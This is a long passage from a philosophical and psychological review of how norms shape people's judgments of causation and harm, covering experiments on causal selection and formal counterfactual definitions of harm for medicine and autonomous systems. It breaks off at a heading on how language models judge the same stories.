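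Schwenkler and Sievers regard this as strong evidence for their view, because the triangle's flight seems to depend on both shapes just as its breaking does. But in the earlier rounds, one jump was always enough to throw the triangle into the air, while it took two to shatter it. "Bounced" therefore described a disjunctive structure and "broke" a conjunctive one. Hitchcock and Knobe's account, combined with the sampling model, predicts inflation only for breaking, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two views.

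Norms affected "broke" and "caused to break" similarly, but the two expressions aren't interchangeable. Schwenkler and Sievers cite experiments by Phillip Wolff in which people preferred "The girl broke the vase" when she threw a ball straight at it, and "The girl caused the vase to break" when she bounced the ball off her foot into the vase. A verb like "break" suggests that little came between the act and the result, while "cause" allows for intermediate steps.

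"Harm" probably resembles "kill" and "break" in both respects, although Schwenkler and Sievers did not test it. It names a bad result, so on their view a broken rule should make people more willing to say "X harmed her" as well as "X caused her harm". It should also need a more direct connection between act and result than "caused" does. Saying that Professor Smith caused the receptionist harm sounds a little dramatic, and saying that he harmed her sounds odder still, because several hours and a phone call separate his act from her problem. High ratings for "caused" in the experiments therefore don't show that people would say "harmed".

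Hart and Honoré identified an apparent paradox in the phrase "caused harm." Either it is true of far too many people, or it already means that someone is responsible and so can't be a reason for holding that person responsible. Schwenkler and Sievers compare the two uses of causal verbs to the stages of a trial, where witnesses first establish the facts and the jury then reaches a conclusion. "He took a pen" is like one of the facts, and "he caused the problem" is like the jury's conclusion. If they are right, "he harmed her" would usually be like a conclusion too.

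### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Abnormal deflation is the hardest result for explanations that involve blame. When one person is enough to set off the motion detector, Billy's causal rating falls if he was forbidden to enter. Alicke's model and the accountability and responsibility views all predict a rise. Driver's suggestion doesn't help, since naming Billy should be more natural if the question sounds like a search for a culprit. The detector would have gone off without Billy whether or not he had permission, so this can't explain why he would be less accountable when forbidden.

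Deflation is a small effect, so it would be risky to reject four explanations because of it alone. But the four also have trouble with supersession in the story about the deleted viruses. The wires, the dice and the faulty lever are hard to explain for Alicke, and for anyone who says that "cause" means moral responsibility. Driver could extend the pragmatic explanation to these cases by saying that mentioning the black wire is misleading, since that wire was where it belonged. But this amounts to saying that people cite what is abnormal, and it drops the claim that they are avoiding an accusation.

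The alternatives account can't explain the effect of habits in the pen story, or why people were more reluctant to name Alice or Zoe as a cause when the computer lost customer data than when it sent an empty e-mail. The responsibility view explains both easily.

In Gill and colleagues' experiments, an offence raised a person's causal rating much more than a malfunction raised the rating of a wire or an organ. The comparison is rough because the stories differed in other ways, but this difference is also what we would expect if people pick out the abnormal factor in every kind of case, and a wish to hold someone accountable adds to the rating when that factor is a person who did wrong.

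## What causal selection is good for

People may select causes by imagining alternatives, by looking for someone to blame, or by both. Either way, naming one factor adds nothing to the causal structure, but Hitchcock and Knobe think it helps people choose among the changes that would have prevented the harm.

### The factor worth changing

A student who gets an F wonders how she could have avoided it. She might have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the drinking is worth her attention. According to *Cause and Norm*, causal structure covers every factor that people could change to alter an outcome, and the actual causes are the ones they should change.

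Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's habit of naming an abnormal factor as the cause usually leads them to a good target for intervention, even though they don't first ask what they should change. The claim is about what the habit is good for and doesn't define "cause". Hitchcock and Knobe compare it with the common view that causal knowledge is valuable because it helps people intervene. If children whose parents beat them tend to become violent adults, the correlation is enough to predict which children will become violent, but stopping the beatings will prevent the violence only if the beatings cause it. Causal knowledge is valuable for this reason even though stars also have causes and effects that nobody could ever manipulate.

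They give a separate reason for each kind of norm. For statistical norms, they return to the reviewer who rejects papers for overusing "and". The writers could have avoided the rejection by getting a different reviewer or by removing most of the "ands". Such reviewers are rare, so removing the "ands" would not help the next paper. Avoiding reviewers with bizarre views would help in general. When people say that the reviewer's views caused the rejection, they point to the fix that also works in other cases.

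The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. If the hospital in the drug story wanted more patients to get the new drug, encouraging pharmacists to sign would achieve little, because they already sign and the attending doctors would still refuse. Encouraging the doctors would work, and people rate the doctor as more of a cause of the recovery.

When a cause violates a moral norm, intervening on it is better because it replaces something bad instead of making something good worse. The receptionist would keep her pens if the professor obeyed the rule, or if the professor went on breaking it and the assistant had to go without. Stopping the professor would be better even if both solutions worked equally well in every future case.

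Norms of proper functioning need a separate justification, since a misplaced wire isn't morally bad. In Hitchcock and Knobe's example, a factory has a rule that Lauren oils the machines and Jane does not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, people rated their agreement that each woman had caused the breakdown on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane, with 35 people rating each. Having Jane do the oiling would also have saved the machine, but she might then neglect her own work. She would have to check with Lauren each time or inspect the machine herself, which she may not know how to do. If everyone keeps to the original design, nobody has to understand the whole factory.

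The moral reason for selecting a rule violation as the cause depends on how good the rule is. Breaking even a silly rule raises causal ratings, but enforcing a silly rule is rarely the best way to prevent harm. The argument also leaves out how hard a change would be. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, but Hitchcock and Knobe's criteria don't include cost. As Woodward points out, lightning is rare but hard to do anything about. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that people who select causes perfectly by these criteria will sometimes miss the best fix, and claim only that the criteria generally lead people toward good ones.

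"Cause and Norm" (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) proposes that people select abnormal causes because those are good targets for intervention. The paper came out before anyone had found abnormal deflation, in which people judge an abnormal event to be less of a cause when another event would have been enough to produce the outcome. In these cases, intervening on the abnormal event doesn't prevent the outcome. If one person is enough to set off a motion detector, making Billy obey his orders to stay away doesn't help, because Suzy still sets it off. Research on what people learn from being told a cause produced a more general version of the proposal.

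### What a listener can infer

When two factors were both necessary for an outcome, people tend to cite the abnormal one as the cause. A listener with the same habit can therefore infer which factor was abnormal from the one the speaker cites. Suppose Suzy needs to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she knows one subject well and the other hardly at all, but not which is which. If Suzy says that she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

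Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether people make such inferences, using animations of the colliding balls and of the office with the motion detector. In the first experiment, 154 people began by choosing an explanation for one scene. As usual, most chose the abnormal cause in the conjunctive structure (89%) but not in the disjunctive one (32%). They then saw a similar scene without any information about what was normal, and learned which of the two causes a man called Ben had cited to explain it. They rated whether the cause he cited was the normal or the abnormal one, on a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). The average rating was 85 in the conjunctive structure and 41 in the disjunctive one.

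The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants knew what was normal but couldn't see whether the outcome needed both causes (conjunctive) or only one (disjunctive). On a scale from 0 (certainly disjunctive) to 100 (certainly conjunctive), their average rating was 74 if Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27 if he had cited the normal one. Participants therefore inferred something about how the system worked from one short explanation.

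Kirfel and colleagues compared these guesses with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. In the second experiment, participants themselves chose the abnormal cause 87% of the time in the conjunctive structure and 33% of the time in the disjunctive one. If the two structures were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a conjunctive structure after someone cites the abnormal cause is:

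0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

This is close to the average guess of 74. For a normal cause, the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues report 0.275, which seems to be a mistake, so listeners were more cautious in this case than they would be if they followed the rule.

The inferences work only if speaker and listener select causes in the same way, and people differ in how they do this. Only 80 of the 143 participants chose the abnormal cause in the conjunctive structure and the normal one in the disjunctive structure. Another 44 chose the abnormal cause in both. Ben's choice of cause moved the average guess by 59 points among the 80 and by 31 points among the 44. The listener must also know which norms the speaker has in mind, which is easy in an office with one posted rule and harder on a subject like euthanasia.

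A shared habit of citing certain causes helps people communicate, but this doesn't explain why they have this particular habit. Listeners could make all the same inferences if everyone cited normal causes in conjunctive structures and abnormal ones in disjunctive structures. Kirfel and colleagues make this point, and suggest that people have this habit because they cite the factor it would be most useful to change.

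They show this with the balls. Ball A gets past its blocker 20% of the time and ball B gets past its blocker 80% of the time. For each ball, we can take the probability that ball E goes through the gate if we make sure the ball gets past, and subtract the probability if we make sure it doesn't:

| Structure | Changing ball A (20%) | Changing ball B (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
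| One ball enough | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The rare event is the better target when both balls are necessary, and the common event is the better target when either ball is enough. People tend to select these same events as causes.

The calculation explains choices better than it explains ratings. Each number in the table depends only on how often the other ball gets through. This is the older measure of causal strength, which predicts supersession but not inflation, so it can't explain why forbidding Billy to enter the office changes his own rating.

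Kirfel and colleagues argue that listeners rarely understand a situation well enough to work out what to change without a hint. Suppose someone who knows neither the causal structure nor the probabilities hears that E went through the gate because of ball A. Either both balls were needed and A was the unlikely one, or one was enough and A was the likely one. In both cases, A is the ball to change. A listener who understood the whole situation could work this out unaided, but may still be glad to skip the calculation.

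Inflation may be stronger than deflation because speakers want to mention something the listener doesn't already expect, as well as something worth changing. In a conjunctive structure the abnormal factor satisfies both aims, but in a disjunctive structure the aims conflict. Kirfel and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

When people select the most useful factor as the cause, they can choose only from factors that actually contributed to the outcome. If a patient takes a medicine but recovers for some unrelated reason, the medicine did not cause the recovery, even if it is the best treatment for the next patient.

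### Selection as one causal question among many

Woodward thinks this distinction is often lost. Adam Morris and others have proposed that a single process gives every factor a rating. For a forest fire, the rating might be zero for the colour of a camper's shirt, small for the oxygen and large for the match that started it. Woodward replies that people ask many different questions about the same causal structure, and only some of the answers depend on what is normal. The probability that a poison kills someone who drinks it doesn't depend on how many people drink it, so it is still useful in a place where poisonings are more common. We can also ask about one factor's total effect on another, or its effect along one route. Selection answers another question, and there is no single concept of causation that must either include norms or exclude them.

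Woodward isn't troubled by the idea that causal selection depends on our goals, because once we specify a goal, there is usually a fact about which answer is right. For example, if someone wants to start a fire in a forest full of dry leaves, where lit matches are rare, adding a match will work better than adding more leaves. People with different goals may select different causes without contradicting each other. But this doesn't tell us which goal to have. If two people name different causes of a patient's death because they disagree about euthanasia, each may be answering a different question correctly, and they still have a moral disagreement.

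Woodward considers three rationales for the way people select causes. One is that they look for causes with a good combination of necessity and sufficiency, as in Icard and colleagues' formula.

Another proposal is that people look for the best intervention. Woodward defends it without assuming that they want the outcome or want to avoid it. If dry leaves are already present, supplying a match is the better way to start a fire, while removing either the match or the leaves would prevent one equally well, so the match is never the worse target. Suppose instead that there are two diseases, each fatal by itself, one common and one rare. Fighting the common disease is the better way to prevent deaths, while either disease would work for causing one. The common cause is then never the worse target, which matches abnormal deflation.

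The remaining rationale, which Woodward credits to Patricia Cheng, is that people treat selection as a problem of attribution. If a doctor doesn't know which of two diseases produced a patient's symptoms, the more common one is the better guess. This would explain why, in a disjunctive structure, the formula reduces to the probability of the factor. But participants in the experiments don't need to guess, because they know that both causes were present. Conjunctive structures require another step. People would have to ask why a fire usually fails to start, answer that there is usually no match, and conclude that the match caused the fire that did start. Woodward rightly thinks that this rationale needs more research.

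The rationales give different results in one of his examples. Malnutrition doesn't kill by itself, but it makes many infections fatal that a well-nourished person would survive. Suppose that half of the people in a region are malnourished, that there are ten such infections, and that each person has an independent 10% chance of catching each one. About 33% of the people will die. Eliminating one infection lowers this to about 31%, whereas ending malnutrition lowers it to zero, so the intervention rationale clearly favors selecting malnutrition. For a malnourished patient who had just one infection, however, Icard and colleagues' formula gives a causal strength of 0.95 for the infection and 0.83 for the malnutrition. The attribution rationale gives no clear answer, because the result depends on which absences we compare. Half of the people are well nourished, 90% don't have this particular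 infection, and only 35% have no infection at all.

When a malnourished person dies of an infection, a doctor filling in the death certificate would probably write down the infection, and a public health researcher might name the malnutrition. Woodward knows of no experiment on such cases. He thinks people should select malnutrition even if most don't, because malnutrition would lead to death in combination with many different infections. If he is right, we can use the purpose of causal selection to criticise how people select causes, as well as to defend it.

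### Whether norms belong to causation itself

Bebb and Beebee worry about what causal selection implies for causation in the world. Many philosophers regard causation as a natural relation between events that holds independently of anyone's interests. If norms help to determine what causes what, then a different office rule would have changed who caused the problem with the pens, even if everyone had moved in exactly the same way. They also discuss scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen is rare, who watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. The forest rangers say that the lightning caused the fire, while the Venusians would supposedly say that the oxygen did.

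Woodward replies that the rangers and the Venusians are asking different questions. Bebb and Beebee want to know whether the ordinary concept of causation is egalitarian. They think that the experiments haven't settled this, partly because most of them ask about one person at a time. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, more than 90% of participants said that a computer deleted some e-mails because both people had logged on, although only one of them had broken a rule. But Reuter and colleagues also let people answer "both", and most still named Zoe alone when she broke company policy. Randolph Clarke and others even told some participants that a car accident had many causes. This made no difference, and only 38% of participants agreed at least slightly that the driver who had obeyed the traffic rules was one of the causes.

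Finding the right psychological mechanism would not settle whether people make a mistake in selecting causes, either. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept Hitchcock and Knobe's idea that normal alternatives come to mind more easily, but they call the result a bias. People similarly misjudge how common something is when examples of it come to mind easily. Hitchcock and Knobe think the tendency to consider normal alternatives helps people find good interventions.

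McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* defends a view of causation without norms while accepting that norms affect people's judgments. On this view, which McDonald calls causal relativism, one event causes another only relative to a set of alternative possibilities. The professor's act caused the problem relative to the possibility that only the assistant took a pen, and the assistant's act caused it relative to the possibility that only the professor did. Both relations are real and neither is more fundamental; norms only lead people to pay attention to the one involving the professor.

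McDonald also answers the argument that a concept of actual causation would be pointless without norms. People may have a concept because of how they learn, whether or not it has a special purpose. In 1946 the psychologist Albert Michotte reported that when one moving shape touches another and stops, and the other moves off along the same path, people see the first launch the second. The impression disappears if the gap or delay between the two movements is large enough. Even newborns seem to be sensitive to such cues, which are all present in a single event, whereas norms concern what usually happens or should happen in events of some type. McDonald concludes that children start with a concept of causation that involves no norms, and that adults still refer to the same relation but have more ways of identifying it.

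This account is plausible for collisions but less convincing for omissions, since Jack's failure to water the plant involves no visible contact. McDonald admits that norms might already affect which cues infants notice, a possibility researchers would have to test.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, even a reasoner who knew the complete causal structure behind every outcome, and never made a mistake in reasoning from it, should keep selecting causes as long as it had goals to achieve and norms to respect. It would gain less from selection than we do, because it could calculate the best change directly. But it would still need a short way to tell other people what to change, and they would understand it best if it cited the causes they expect.

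On Woodward's view, a reasoner would have one model of what depends on what, and would separately select causes from it when a question came with a goal. The reasoner would sometimes disagree with ordinary people, for example by naming malnutrition where they name the infection. McDonald's view leads to a similar practice, except that the reasoner would regard the assistant's act as a cause too, relative to other possibilities.

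If Blanchard and Schaffer are right, causal selection is a mistake and the reasoner should drop it. The reasoner would consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen as readily as what would have happened if the professor had not, and call both acts causes. It would still have to decide whom to send the next reminder to, and the professor would still be the sensible choice. But it would have to choose by asking what it should change, without first concluding that the professor was more of a cause.

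An egalitarian who thinks that selection affects only what people say could let the reasoner talk as we do. It would say that the professor caused the problem and not mention the assistant. We would notice the difference only if we asked it whether the assistant had also caused the problem, to which it would answer yes.

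## From causing an outcome to harming someone

After deciding what caused a bad outcome, people still have to decide whether anyone harmed anyone. Norms may affect both decisions. Failures to act are a good place to look for the influence of norms, because everyone constantly fails to do things that would have prevented some harm.

### Plants that nobody watered

Jack promised to water the neighbour's houseplant but didn't, and it died. It would have lived if either he or the Queen had watered it. If Jack were a paid gardener, the only difference would be that he had a contract instead of a promise.

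In 2005 the philosopher Sarah McGrath made norms part of the definition of causation by omission. She holds that an omission causes an event if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a "normal would-be preventer" of the event. When a plant dies unwatered, Jack's failure to water it is a cause because he was supposed to water it, but the Queen's failure is not. If ordinary people think as McGrath does, they should deny that an omission was a cause when it broke no norm, rather than just give it a lower causal rating.

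Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) tested this prediction in *Cause by Omission and Norm*. In their first experiment, 58 people read about an invented game in which players called Bashers throw balls at the other team's Runners. Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit. When the rules let Zach speak, 72% agreed that his silence caused Harmon to get out, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it.

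Another 65 people read about a machine that breaks down because nobody oils it. Janet is supposed to oil it, and Kate is either her backup or has no such duty. About 95% said that Janet's omission caused the breakdown, whatever Kate's role was. When Kate was the backup, 92% said that her omission caused it, compared with 21% when she wasn't. People can therefore accept two omissions as causes of one event. Supersession should have made Janet seem less of a cause when Kate was also at fault, but agreement about Janet was so high that a small drop would have been hard to detect.

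Henne and colleagues also tested two acts that each broke a rule. Scott and Frederick each take a dollar from a jar that holds two, though neither is allowed to, and their flatmate Kathy can't buy milk. If she needs one dollar, both thefts are necessary to stop her, and if she needs two, either is enough. The 121 participants rated each man as more of a cause when either theft was enough (6.07 and 6.19 on a seven-point scale) than when both were necessary (5.14 each). This is a problem for Icard and colleagues' formula. If p is the probability that people imagine each theft, the formula gives each theft a causal strength of p when either is enough and 1 − p(1 − p) when both are necessary, and the second value is never smaller than the first.

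Participants might say "caused" only because they guess that the researchers want to hear it. To rule this out, the researchers had 136 people read that Kate didn't oil the machine and that this "allowed" it to break down, and later asked them to fill in the verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48% when she wasn't. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this difference. But almost half of the participants misremembered the verb even when Kate had broken no norm, which fits a difference of degree better than McGrath's sharp distinction.

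All of these experiments were about the word "caused", and people who say that Kate caused the breakdown may not say that she harmed the machine's owner.

### Better off without it

Philosophers who define harm often start from a simple comparison. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes this as a main contender among theories of harm. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If u(o) is how well off she is in the actual outcome o, and u(o′) is how well off she would have been without the event, the event harmed her if:

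u(o) < u(o′)

The formula contains no norms, so it would suit someone who wants to define harm by causal structure and wellbeing alone. Ben Bradley raised two problems for it. In one of his cases, which *Harm* reproduces, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, so on the comparative account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. The comparative account also implies that the Queen harmed Jack's neighbour, as did everyone else who could have watered the plant.

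The other problem for the comparative account is pre-emption. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack didn't harm him. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it.

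Only one of these problems seems to need norms. The heart attack killed Batman for the same reason that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and a detailed enough causal model can represent this without including what was supposed to happen. But the golf clubs depended on Batman just as the plant depended on Jack. If Jack harmed his neighbour and Batman didn't harm Robin, the difference must come from something other than causal structure, such as the promise.

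### Worse off than what?

Norcross (2005) offered a contextual account of harm in *Harming In Context*. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, quotes the later version from Norcross's book *Morality by Degrees*, on which an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been "had the appropriate alternative been performed". The conversation about the act helps determine which alternative is appropriate.

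Norcross imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. People discussing his plans for investing the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing how badly he treated his father can truly say that it benefited him.

It is hard to find one alternative to compare an act with that works in every case. Suppose a scientist who is about to torture someone gives a passer-by control of a hundred buttons. If she does nothing, the victim will suffer the most pain. Button 99 will reduce the pain slightly, and button 0 will spare him completely. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she benefited him, even though she could have spared him completely. Comparing the act with what the agent would most likely have done otherwise has a different problem.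 A violent man who chokes someone would benefit his victim if he would otherwise have done something worse, so the worse his character, the more of his attacks would count as benefits.

Eggleston defends comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had been inactive or absent. He accepts that pressing 99 benefited the victim, but holds that the agent still did something terrible because she could have pressed 0. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that facts about harm would then have no bearing on how we should judge her. In his view, people's moral concerns help determine the appropriate alternative, which in almost any conversation would be pressing 0. The agent therefore harmed the victim, because we compare what she did with what she should have done.

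Eggleston objects that someone could then truly call an act a harming one day and truly deny it the next, although the act had not changed. Norcross compares "harm" with "polite", whose standards also vary, and expects this to be rare, since almost any conversation about poking someone in the eye with a stick will treat it as a harm. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds the appropriate alternative hard to specify and prefers a contrastive account, which makes the comparison explicit. We could then say that the will harmed Norcross compared with no will and benefited him compared with disinheritance. But Jack's neighbour wants to know whether Jack harmed him, and a list of comparisons doesn't answer that unless one comparison matters more than the others.

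Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) bases the answer on people's rights. Feinberg was asking what the criminal law may punish, and for that purpose he counted a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it also wronged the person. According to *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), he concluded that the law may hold a bystander liable for not rescuing a stranger in serious danger when the rescue would have been easy. This makes sense if the stranger has a right to an easy rescue. Robin has no right to golf clubs, so Batman didn't harm him in Feinberg's sense, while Jack's neighbour at least had a claim on Jack. The conclusion about bystanders is controversial, and people can disagree about it while agreeing on every fact about what the bystander could have done.

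### A default outcome

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that could apply to autonomous systems, which have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. They start with a causal model made of structural equations and add a number u(o) for how good each outcome is for the person. They also add a default utility d, the level below which an outcome can count as a harm. An act x harms someone if it leads to an outcome o and there is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′ such that:

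H1: u(o) < d
H2: x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

To check whether an act x caused the outcome, we replace x with an alternative x′ and may hold other variables fixed at their actual values. Batman died of a heart attack before a cannonball struck him, so we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

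H1 resolves the golf clubs example. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, he is not below it, so Batman didn't harm him. If Batman were a professional golfer who had given Robin, his caddy, new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be that Robin gets them, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them. The default also matters when Batman leaves a restaurant without tipping. Beckers and colleagues think that he harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The two cases can have the same equations and utilities and differ only in d. These verdicts rest on the researchers' own intuitions, but they are hard to dispute.

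The definition lets whoever builds the model choose the default, d. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain can describe this as a disagreement about d.

People can also disagree about which alternatives belong in the model. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and let d be 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob is unhurt if we remove the swerve while holding fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one. So the car counts as having harmed Bob, even though he would have been worse off if it had not swerved.

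Beckers and colleagues therefore add a condition for strict harm, that the act left the person no better off than the alternative actually would have. The swerve fails this condition because its outcome for Bob is valued at 0.5 and the alternative's at 0. But Bob says that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If we believe him and count an alert among the car's options, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer left the alert out of the options because its standard gives drivers ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away.

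### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the default an action instead of an outcome. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action, and count only the cases in which the person would have been better off. If Y is the actual outcome and Y* the outcome under the default action, the expected harm of an action is the average of:

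max{0, U(Y*) − U(Y)}

In one example, half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, so 80% survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. Both treatments have the same survival rate, but many people would prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

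If we count survival as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies and would have survived under the default action. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the allergic patients would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues assume that natural recovery, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent. On that assumption, we can also work out the expected harm for the other possible defaults:

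| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

With the same drugs and patients, withholding treatment harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but harms 30% of patients if the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues use this to distinguish a passing bystander from a doctor. The bystander has no duty of care and fails to benefit a dying patient, while the doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, so not giving it harms the patient. In Feinberg's cases of easy rescue, some bystanders would also count as harming the person they fail to help.

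Richens and colleagues propose that an AI system should maximize utility minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids causing harm. For any λ above 0, the system would choose treatment 1 over treatment 2 if the default were no treatment, but it would choose treatment 2 if that were the default.

### Which definition works better

Beckers and colleagues object that whoever takes the default action is counted as doing no harm. Suppose the guidelines call for treatment 2, and a doctor who follows them kills an allergic patient. If the default is what the guidelines require, the harm is 0, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the question is about the drug, so we should compare the drug with no treatment. That gives the right verdict, but we must then know what someone is asking before we can choose the default.

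Richens and colleagues have a stronger objection to default utilities. Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, and she has no obligation to. Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Eve harmed Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But Alice's gift would have prevented the robbery, so on Beckers and colleagues' definition Alice harmed him too. A single default for Bob can't distinguish the two women, because the difference between them depends on what each owed him.

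Similarly, if Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it, Bob ends up at the natural default of keeping what he had. H1 then fails, so Alice's theft does not count as harming him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by measuring harm along particular causal paths, ignoring Eve's gift when they assess the theft.

Choosing which paths to count brings back the same difficulty, as Richens and colleagues show with two more cases. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have equivalent causal models, but people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him and might deny that she harmed him by shooting him. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and include it in the shooting,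 on the grounds that Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. They also cite a 2007 study by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich as evidence that people are more likely to attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than to someone who causes it as a side effect. This evidence is about harm itself and suggests that paths matter to ordinary people too, but it doesn't explain why the two cases should get different paths.

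### Harm in medicine and AI since 2022

Later work on AI has mostly kept the comparison and adapted the baseline to the task. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that helps an expert classify things, for example by narrowing down the possible answers. The software can cause harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone, and the aim is to keep the average harm below a limit that the user sets. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures how much harm a decision would cause, compared with a baseline decision, according to an AI system's own internal model. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm as the proportion of individuals who would do worse under one action than another, even if the first is better on average.

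Medical statisticians have questioned the comparison itself. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that it can go in a circle when there are three treatments. In their invented example about tuberculosis, outcomes run from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
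| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms will therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than they would have done without treatment.

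The circle arises because the baseline changes when strong antibiotics become the standard of care after the first switch. If the doctor kept no treatment as the default throughout, the probability of harm would rank the treatments consistently. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the standard of care. All three tuberculosis treatments have an average utility of 3.5, so none counts as harmful. This is a sensible way to choose a treatment, but it is less useful for deciding who harmed a particular patient. Both of Richens and colleagues' treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither would count as harmful, even though treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it. The method also still needs a standard of care for comparison.

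AI companies also use ordinary language to instruct their models about harm. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude. Claude has to weigh several factors case by case, including the difference its action makes, whether Claude is the proximate cause of the harm, and how responsible Claude is, which may depend on whether someone deceived it. The guidance separates making a difference from being responsible, whereas a single number for harm combines them.

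### Who harmed the receptionist

In the pen story, a norm can enter a harm judgment at three points, one of which is the baseline that a person is owed. If the receptionist can expect to have a pen, she falls below the default utility when the pens run out. If the department expected her to bring her own, she would not fall below it, and nobody would have harmed her on Beckers and colleagues' definition.

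If she can expect a pen, H2 is true of both the professor and the assistant, so both harmed her. Under their definition, whether she suffered a harm depends on a default, but all causes of that harm count equally, as they would for an egalitarian.

The choice of alternative can also affect whether both the professor and the assistant count as having harmed the receptionist. On Richens and colleagues' definition, we can take the professor's default action to be leaving the pens alone, since the rule forbids him to take one, and the assistant's to be taking one, since she is allowed to. The professor's harm is then 1 and the assistant's is 0, which matches what the students said about who caused the problem. If the default for both is to leave the pens alone, both harmed the receptionist.

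A norm can also affect which factors a modeller considers. The verdict can cover the person who ordered too few pens only if the model includes the order, and the Queen, who could have sent a box of pens, only if the model includes her. Beckers and colleagues accept that there is often no single correct choice of variables. A modeller who leaves the Queen out because nobody would expect her to supply pens has applied a norm before calculating anything.

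## How language models judge the same stories

Researchers now use the stories about pens, wires and motion detectors to test language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. In some tests they ask a model to predict what most people would say, and in others they ask it to judge for itself who caused the outcome or who is to blame. An egalitarian philosopher who had read the experiments could predict that most people would name the professor and still think the assistant was just as much a cause. Likewise, a language model that predicts people's answers well might not pick out the professor in its own judgments.

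### A collection of stories from the literature

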